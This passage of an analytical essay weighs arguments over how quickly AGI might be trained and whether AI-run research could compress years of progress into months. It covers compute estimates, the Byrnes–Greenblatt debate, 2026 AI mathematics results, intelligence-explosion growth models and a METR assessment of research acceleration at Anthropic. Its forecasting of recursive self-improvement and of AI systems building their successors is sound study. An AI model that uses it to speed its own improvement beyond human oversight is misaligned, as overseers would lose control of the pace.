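The single gaming card fits poorly with Byrnes's other figures. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, and the card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does at most about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. It would need nearly eight years, though he suggests "many months". He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks. At the speed assumed in the table, ten chips would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, a quarter of what is needed, which is close for a rough guess.

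Memory is another difficulty. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, argues that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because one card does not have enough memory. Byrnes had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, despite its 100 trillion connections. According to Byrnes, Cannell objects that compressing memory that much would greatly increase the computation needed to use it.

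Byrnes answers by comparing human thought with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimates that one training step on GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and abstract ideas, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, a human thought takes about 3 × 10¹² operations, ten times as many. This assumes that a training step and a thought do comparable work, and there is little evidence that they do. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit on stored information to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. That is more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, but Byrnes kept his original guess about the card.

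A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objected to the speed figure. Graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense arithmetic, where every number is used. Brain signals are sparse, with most connections inactive at any moment, so a card running a brain-like algorithm might do far less useful work each second.

These objections make training on a single card unlikely. They do much less to weaken the claim that training could take months, because Cannell's figure of 1,000 cards is still within reach of many companies.

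### Learning in parallel, and evolution's share

To fit 30 years of human learning into 29 days, a machine must learn about 380 times as fast as a person. Either one learner runs at that speed, or hundreds of copies each learn for a month and then combine what they have learned.

Language models are easy to train in parallel. The training program processes many texts at once and averages the resulting adjustments to the network. Nobody knows whether a brain-like method would allow this, since some lessons may make sense only after earlier ones have been learned. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of more than 100-fold from faster hardware, parallel learning and the removal of human inefficiencies. Fitting 20 years of growing up into his "couple of weeks" would require a speed-up of about 520-fold. The learner's surroundings would also have to keep pace. Text and simulations can run at any speed with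 enough compute, but a robot learning to pour water is limited by how fast water falls.

The calculation also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra estimated that repeating that whole process would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure and far beyond any computer.

Leaving this out makes sense if researchers can discover by thought and experiment what evolution found by trial and error. The 10²⁴ FLOP is then the compute needed for a training run once they know the algorithm, and doesn't include the work of discovering it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuning by evolution, but he thinks a small team could reproduce that tuning by trial and error.

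The opposite view is that people learn quickly because they inherit good assumptions about the world. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argued that ordinary learning algorithms match people once researchers give them informative starting assumptions, and that human learning looks less impressive on problems where people's own assumptions are useless. If that is right, people's apparent advantage comes partly from inherited knowledge, which a new method would have to get from somewhere, most likely from more data and compute.

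### Why no developer would train for years

If AGI needed 80 chip-years of training, developers would split the work across many chips rather than run one for 80 years. Epoch AI weighed the benefit of starting a training run early against the benefit of waiting for better equipment, and put the limit for a sensible run at roughly nine months.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, T. Chips, budgets and algorithms improve all the time, but the developer has to commit to a set of them when the run begins. Let the effective compute available per year grow as e^(gt), where g is the combined rate of improvement. A run of length L starts at T − L and achieves a total proportional to:

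L × e^(g(T − L))

The total is greatest when L = 1/g. If the combined improvement is 3.8-fold a year, g is about 1.33 and the best length is nine months. If it is twelvefold a year, the best length is about five months.

Faster algorithmic progress makes training runs shorter. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gave this as a reason to expect somewhat shorter runs than in the past. The effect should be stronger for a new method, since early improvements tend to come quickly. Byrnes doubts that anyone would spend a year on a run when a few months of work could first make the algorithm much faster.

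If a training run would take ten years, the developer buys more chips or waits for better ones. Total compute is therefore more informative than the length of the run, because it determines whether a university group could be the first developer or only one of a handful of companies could.

### Would the first versions be weak?

New technologies usually work badly at first. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes this his main point in replying to *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that somebody will run an inefficient version of the new method on a very large cluster before anyone has an efficient one. He expects the resulting system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence.

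Greenblatt imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Using the middle estimate for the brain, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips about nine and a half months. Only the largest companies could attempt this training run, and it would be close to the longest that makes economic sense. Further progress would depend on how fast researchers improved the algorithm and how fast the world produced chips.

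He also doubts that a simple core implies a short development period. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, he says, yet reaching their present ability took many years of research.

Byrnes accepts that the method will work badly before it works well, but he thinks few people will notice the bad versions. Language models can already do a great deal, so he expects a new method to attract little attention or money until it does something they cannot. He thinks it will be almost finished by then. He asks gradualists to name the obstacle that would keep a system at a useful but sub-human level through hundreds of person-years of work, and says he cannot think of one.

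In the same discussion, another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that help on their own. A third commenter pointed out that engineers copying a finished machine may not go through those steps. A copy of a modern steam engine may not run until the last part is in place, even though the design developed step by step from cruder engines.

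Greenblatt thinks developers could smooth the transition by combining the new method with language models, or by training it to imitate people on 10²⁶ FLOP of good data. Byrnes expects imitation to interfere with the new method, because a language model in training learns to repeat a baffling remark, whereas a person would ask what it means. Greenblatt replies that people learn by imitation too, and that the question is whether developers can make any use of human data.

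Byrnes and Greenblatt both draw evidence from the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Byrnes sees this as a model for the new method. Greenblatt replies that earlier Go programs took many years to climb through the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled amateur to a strongly superhuman player takes 30 to 300 times more compute, even with a method like AlphaGo Zero's.

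He expects compute to help less with more general abilities. He measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people differ, and puts the gap between skilled and strongly superhuman at about 5.5. Near the level of top human experts, he expects ten times more compute to add about 1.2. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. That would raise a lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁸, hundreds of times the compute of the largest runs of 2025. Better algorithms could make up much of the difference, but finding them takes time.

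Byrnes also draws on the history of language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that if his low estimate of progress in their core learning algorithms is right, researchers tend to get close to the best version of a method soon after they start working on it. A new method would then leave little room for long, slow improvement. He calls this weak evidence, and the higher estimates of algorithmic progress would support the opposite conclusion.

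Greenblatt's argument about the first system is more convincing, because developers with spare data centres have a strong incentive to run a promising method at a scale that makes up for its flaws. He still expects a fast transition, taking between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He and Byrnes disagree more about whether a small group could do it unnoticed than about whether it could happen within a year or two.

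### Does discovery need large experiments?

If finding a better algorithm takes enormous experiments, a small group is unlikely to find one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

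The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. One modern chip at the speed assumed above could repeat them in about 28 hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute part of a transformer, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model among chips, used hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

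About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about the same share would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Among innovations that took more than negligible compute to develop, total compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware capacity used grew 2.14-fold. Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money on experiments. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The growth may partly reflect the greater supply of chips, since researchers who have more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to.

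Barnett counted only published successes, so his totals leave out failed attempts and the later work of showing that an idea holds up at scale. He also had no data on the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Omitting the later work matters most for improvements whose benefits depend on scale. Epoch AI notes that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, so a small laboratory could invent such a method without being able to show how much it helps.

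The catalogue therefore supports Byrnes's view of the resources needed to come up with the idea, but not his view of the resources needed to turn it into AGI, because every item in it went into a model that required a very large training run.

### Would someone have found it already?

Companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI. One objection is that if a vastly better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes associates this argument with Christiano, and Hanson's view of innovation suggests a similar conclusion.

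Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These are poor comparisons because AI has thousands of researchers working on it, and luggage did not. He adds nuclear chain reactions, which first required advances in physics, and suggests that AI may need a similar advance in understanding.

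His best example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had still not proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. He added that a hard problem can have a simple solution, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that solved the problem. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

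The result supports part of Byrnes's reply. Capable people can look for a solution for 167 years before anyone finds it, so failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. The proof does not look simple, though. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians may eventually extract a short central idea, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that to take years. So far, the proof looks more like Hanson's accumulation of many contributions than a compact insight that everyone had missed.

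### Have language models stalled?

The proof is harder to reconcile with the premise that language models lack something essential. Byrnes defended that premise again in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute, but he argues that it supplies only a tiny share of what a model learns.

In his invented example, a network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task before training. Imitating human text raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, so imitation contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Reinforcement learning makes the model useful, but on this account it mostly teaches the model when to use methods it already learned from people. A commenter objected that some bits matter far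 more than others, because a change in how a model reasons affects everything it does.

By August 2026, Byrnes was discussing AI's mathematical results under the same post. He wrote that mathematicians who studied these results could understand them quickly with the concepts they already had. He contrasted this with the centuries of work that turned early number theory into a deep modern subject, and argued that language models were adding a little to that body of work but building nothing comparable of their own.

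The results then became harder to describe in this way:

- On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had improved a longstanding result on a related question.
- In September, OpenAI's model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. It was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.
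- In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering".
- In November came the full proof, only three months after the failed attempt.

Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose report Torres summarises, thought mathematicians would probably accept the November proof before anyone understood it. That is very different from the quick understanding Byrnes described in August, and it is strong evidence against any version of Byrnes's premise that limits language models to small additions to human knowledge.

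A narrower version of the claim still holds. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, while Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematics also has a vast human literature for models to imitate and proofs that a computer can check, and Byrnes expects models to do best under those two conditions. Founding a company offers much less of either, and METR's recent tests found that models still did worse where success depended on judgement.

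The premise is hard to test because Byrnes has not said what would refute it. In 2025 he wrote that "we’ll find out one way or the other quite soon". A year later he maintained that language models lack, and always will lack, a human kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods. He also admitted that he found it hard to predict from this limit what they will or won't do. If every success by a language model counts as something imitation could achieve, the claim loses most of its value as a forecast.

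Other prominent researchers think something is missing. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning work best in the long run because they can use ever more compute. He thinks language models have scaled up learning but depend on a finite supply of human text and are still weak at creating new data by acting in the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. Yann LeCun left Meta around the same time to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

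These researchers make it more plausible that a better learning method exists. But their arguments about what is missing don't show that such a method would need only a few chips, or that 30 person-years of work would take it from its first impressive result to superintelligence. Those claims rest mainly on Byrnes's interpretation of how the brain works, and the 2026 results don't test them.

The results do bear on how the method might be found. Byrnes expected language models to be helpful research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software. A tool that supplies a crucial step in proving the Riemann hypothesis is far more capable than that. If language models can make similar contributions to AI research, they could help discover the method that replaces them, and Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years would be too long.

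## Could AI-run research compress years of progress into months?

AI systems that do AI research could bring AGI closer without any single great discovery. They might find ordinary improvements faster than people do, and each improvement would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. But the easiest improvements run out first, which would slow progress. Economists have a standard equation for weighing the two effects.

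### The equation for research progress

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how technology in general improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how researchers have since applied it to AI:

Ȧ = δ × L^a × A^(1 − b)

A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

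The exponent a measures the return to parallel effort. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so a is probably lower. At a = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 41%.

The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If b were 0, a fixed staff would raise efficiency by the same percentage every month. At b = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about 29%.

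With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows in percentage terms whenever b is above 0. Jones attributes the steady growth of the past to a rising number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady improvement has required ever more research effort.

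AI changes this because higher efficiency can itself supply the labour. Suppose AI systems can do all of the research. A stock of chips, C, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^a × A^(1 + a − b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^a × A^(a − b). If the stock of chips stays fixed, only A^(a − b) changes. When a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress speeds up even without more people or chips. When a equals b, growth is exponential. When a is less than b, the growth rate falls.

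The substitution leaves out human researchers and assumes that whatever makes a model cheaper to train makes it cheaper to run by the same factor. It also increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### The same condition as a ratio

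In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They state that progress accelerates if r is above 1.

This is the ratio a/b. Suppose research labour and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates. Jones's equation gives efficiency a growth rate of δ × L^a × A^(−b), which stays constant only if a times the growth rate of labour equals b times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grows a/b times as fast as labour, and a/b exceeds 1 exactly when a exceeds b.

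The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from history without knowing a and b separately. If research effort doubles every year while efficiency quadruples, r is 2. The ratio doesn't determine how sharply progress accelerates, which depends on the difference a − b. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + a − b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, Eth and Davidson's r is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1.

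Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They trace every route by which higher efficiency affects the speed of further discovery:

- The direct route is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones.
- The indirect route runs through AI capability. Its strength is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability.

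Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when the contributions of the two routes add up to more than 1. In Jones's equation, the direct route contributes 1 − b and the indirect route contributes a, so the condition is again that a exceeds b.

Elasticities can change as AI improves, so a developer might meet the condition one year and fail it the next. Using a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback in 2026 is below the threshold but rising.

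### How long a thousandfold gain would take

Suppose AI systems take over the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. Ho and colleagues estimated that doublings have historically taken 8.4 months. With a fixed stock of chips, the equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. If a − b is 0.1, each takes about 93% as long, and if a − b is −0.1, each takes about 107% as long. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by 1,024, would take the following times in total.

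| First doubling | a − b = 0.1 | a = b | a − b = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 3.7 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| 8.4 months | 63 months | 84 months | 117 months |

Growth is explosive only in the first column of results, where efficiency would become infinite after about 15 months if the first doubling took one month. Yet the explosive case completes ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, less than twice as fast as the slowing case. Starting speed makes a bigger difference. A developer whose progress is slowing but whose first doubling took half a month reaches that gain in 7 months, slightly sooner than one whose progress is accelerating from a first doubling of one month.

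Whether growth accelerates or slows matters more over longer periods and when a and b are further apart. If the first doubling takes one month, doublings 11 through 20 would take 3.7 months in the accelerating case and 28 months in the slowing one. If a − b were −0.5, even the first ten doublings would take more than six years.

These times assume that nobody adds chips. If a is below b, a growing stock of chips can still keep progress fast. The growth rate of efficiency, δ × C^a × A^(a − b), settles at a/(b − a) times the growth rate of the number of chips. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, that is five times as fast, so doubling the chips every year would eventually raise efficiency 32-fold a year. People outside the industry would have trouble telling this from self-sustaining progress, even though it would depend on adding chips.

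### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a model of this type to estimate probabilities. Their forecast starts when AI can fully automate AI research, so it doesn't cover how soon that will happen. They ran the model many times with different values for three uncertain inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
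| Initial speed-up of software progress over its recent pace | 2 to 32 times |
| Eth and Davidson's r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room for further gains in efficiency before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times |

They concluded that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which came from both chips and software, while the gains in the model come from software alone. Adding chips would speed up progress further.

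To convert years into efficiency gains, they assumed that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the same figure. It multiplies a 1.5-fold annual gain in computation per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain from algorithms, then rounds down. At that rate, three years of progress equals a thousandfold efficiency gain.

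The middle of Davidson and Houlden's ranges is very close to the one-month example. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are 8 for the initial speed-up and 1.2 for r. A speed-up of 8 would shorten an 8.4-month doubling to about a month, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 would produce an r of 1.2. Those values give a thousandfold gain in about 7.5 months. Ten years of progress requires 33 doublings, which would take more than 13 months at the same values, even if software were still far from its limits. That explains most of the difference between 60% and 20%.

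The evidence leaves r very uncertain. Its range runs from sharply slowing to sharply accelerating progress, with somewhat more than half of it above 1 on a logarithmic scale. The 60% figure is best read as a careful summary of two researchers' judgement. "Years of progress" also measures growth in effective compute, and Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody knows how such growth converts into capability. Each tenfold increase in effective compute might add the same modest amount of ability, or ability might grow in proportion to effective compute.

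### The time for one turn of the loop

In Jones's equation, improvement is continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every AI researcher more productive. But a person or an AI system has to design, train, test and deploy each successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

In an extreme case where Ȧ = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of continuous time. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each turn, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in five turns, but it remains finite after any number of turns.

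A vertical asymptote, where the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, therefore requires infinitely many turns before that date. Ord proves that this happens if and only if the turns take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. If successive turns take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, the total never exceeds two years, so an asymptote is possible. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit, and no gain per turn is large enough to produce an asymptote.

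In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, gave an early example of how progress could speed up. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on those computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, they would make infinitely many doublings in four years. This result requires each doubling to take half as long as the last, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can shrink towards zero. Training, testing and manufacturing all take some minimum time.

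Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. If efficiency grew 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. Ord expects something like this, with progress speeding up while automation shortens each turn, then settling into very fast exponential growth once the turns can get no shorter, and finally levelling off.

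Ord's result makes the most extreme version of Good's intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is much less reassuring about the next few years, because governments would struggle as much with a millionfold gain as with an infinite one. Ord makes a similar point when he notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

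### How training runs slow the loop

Large training runs often take up to 90 days. If each generation needs a new three-month run, a developer gets four generations a year, and each must be 5.6 times as efficient as the last for efficiency to rise 1,000-fold in a year. With monthly runs, each would need to be 1.8 times as efficient as the last, and with weekly runs, only 1.14 times.

Research continues during a training run, but the improvements don't help the AI researchers until the new model is ready. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and the researchers' productivity from the one-month example, the thousandfold gain would take 7.5 months if every discovery took effect at once. If new AI researchers arrive only when a run ends, and each run uses the algorithms known when it began, the gain would take about 12 months with one-month runs and 18 months with three-month runs. Training runs of realistic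 length therefore more than double the time, but 18 months is still far less than the seven years that ten doublings would take at the historical rate.

A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs, but the more of the gain it used this way, the less capable the next model would be. After a fourfold gain, for example, it could halve the length of the run and still use twice the effective compute, rather than four times.

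Some improvements don't require a long training run. Ord notes that an improvement loop can take anywhere from decades, for a successor to today's chip-making machines, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. He expects gains from the fastest loops to end quickly because these loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. For example, an AI system that keeps rewriting its supporting software without changing the model will probably soon run out of useful changes.

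Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a quantity, R, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. A small extra gain in research ability grows with each turn of the feedback loop if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The gain can multiply by at most R per turn, however many researchers and chips the developer adds. If R is 2 and a turn takes six months, the gain can double no faster than every six months.

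Burtsev then simulated the path from AGI to superintelligence, with each turn of the feedback loop taking six months, and changed only the strength of the feedback. With no feedback, the step took 72 years. Weak feedback that never became self-amplifying reduced it to 53 years, and three stronger settings reduced it to about 12 years, 2.7 years and five months. He had no data for choosing among these settings and offered them as illustrations. Because five months is shorter than one turn of the loop, all the research in that case is done at the productivity of systems from before AGI.

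With the three stronger settings, R was above 1 for a time, then fell below it because gains became harder to find as the current method approached its limits. A new method could raise those limits and start another burst. Burtsev also found that several laboratories can be self-amplifying as a group even if none is on its own, provided each one's improvements help the others enough. A regulator that measured feedback only within each company could miss this.

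### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A thousandfold increase in AI researchers would not give them more chips for these experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. If research labour and experiments start out equally important and the chips for experiments stay fixed, even unlimited labour could only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5. The limit would be 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9, and there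 would be no limit at 1 or above.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages change relative to chip prices, how a company adjusts its mix of researchers and chips gives some indication of how easily it can substitute one for the other. Their first model used the total compute available for research and gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so compute would not be a bottleneck. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and it gave an elasticity of about 0, which would make compute a severe bottleneck.

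The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether an experiment has to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests laboratories could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

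Davidson had already replied to the general objection in a 2025 essay. He argues that researchers short of compute can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments with a model of given ability. He also points out that training runs have grown faster than companies' total compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments at nearly full scale than they once could, yet algorithmic progress has not visibly slowed. Some kinds of progress need few experiments, and AI researchers could concentrate on those.

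Barnett found that eight modern chips would have been enough to invent about half of the 36 innovations he studied. This gives some support to the idea that AI-run research could compress years of progress into months, though it is weaker evidence for improvements that depend on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what scale dependence would mean. Suppose capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either algorithmic quality (A) or T, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then increase capability only until A reaches T. After that, even a thousandfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing until the developer buys more chips.

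They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips and wanted ways to use them. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Nobody has tested how much such a search would find.

Limited compute is the strongest reason to doubt that AI-run research alone would produce years of progress within months. But if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is only slightly below 1, a large acceleration would still be possible, and existing estimates are far too uncertain to rule that out.

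### How much better software can get

Software cannot become more efficient forever. Ord lists several limits that might stop progress, including how good a neural network or silicon chip can be and how much information the available training data contains. An AI system could reach one of these limits well before any limit on intelligence itself.

A thousandfold gain requires much less room for software to improve than Davidson and Houlden assume. Part of that room is the gap in efficiency between current methods and human learning. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 100 times as much compute as the middle estimate for a human lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10 to 100 times more compute than those runs, matching human efficiency would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Davidson and Houlden's lowest figure for the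 available room is a factor of a million, so they assume that software can become far more efficient than the brain.

Davidson and Houlden have little evidence for how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain. One of them said in a discussion of the forecast that he had asked various people how such improvements might happen and how large they thought the gains would be, and had then asked others to review the answers. He accepted that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range in the forecast, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. This matters mostly for the 20% estimate, because ten years of progress would require a 10¹⁰-fold gain in efficiency. Three years of progress would require no more than matching the efficiency of human learning, if the brain's efficiency is near the middle estimate.

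### Faster AI research without AGI

Efficiency could also rise a thousandfold without producing AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which AI systems need to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. The loop can continue if only narrow capability improves. AI systems might become very good at making training cheaper, and at other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at running a company or judging which research questions matter.

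Broad capability will accelerate too only if it keeps benefiting from higher efficiency. That benefit could shrink if, for example, more efficient training were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, but other work required data that no amount of compute could supply.

The same problem can arise within AI research. If training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems can improve only the second, then even reducing that step's compute to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up while AI systems improve the parts they are good at, then slows once the remaining parts use most of the compute. They expect larger gains in work where answers are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than in designing new kinds of networks.

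Some measures could therefore make progress look unlimited when it isn't. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured. Those tasks may be ordinary ones. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection. Such a system could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at creative work.

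AGI requires broad capability, so this is a serious gap in any argument that goes directly from faster AI research to AGI within months. Narrow research could close the gap by finding the kind of method that Byrnes predicts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to score well on research benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. People would then have a general learner they had not set out to build, at a time when AI systems were already doing much of the research needed to improve it.

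## Has AI already begun to speed up AI research?

Whether AI-run research could make years of progress in months depends largely on how much AI systems already help the people who build them. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

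### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

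The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

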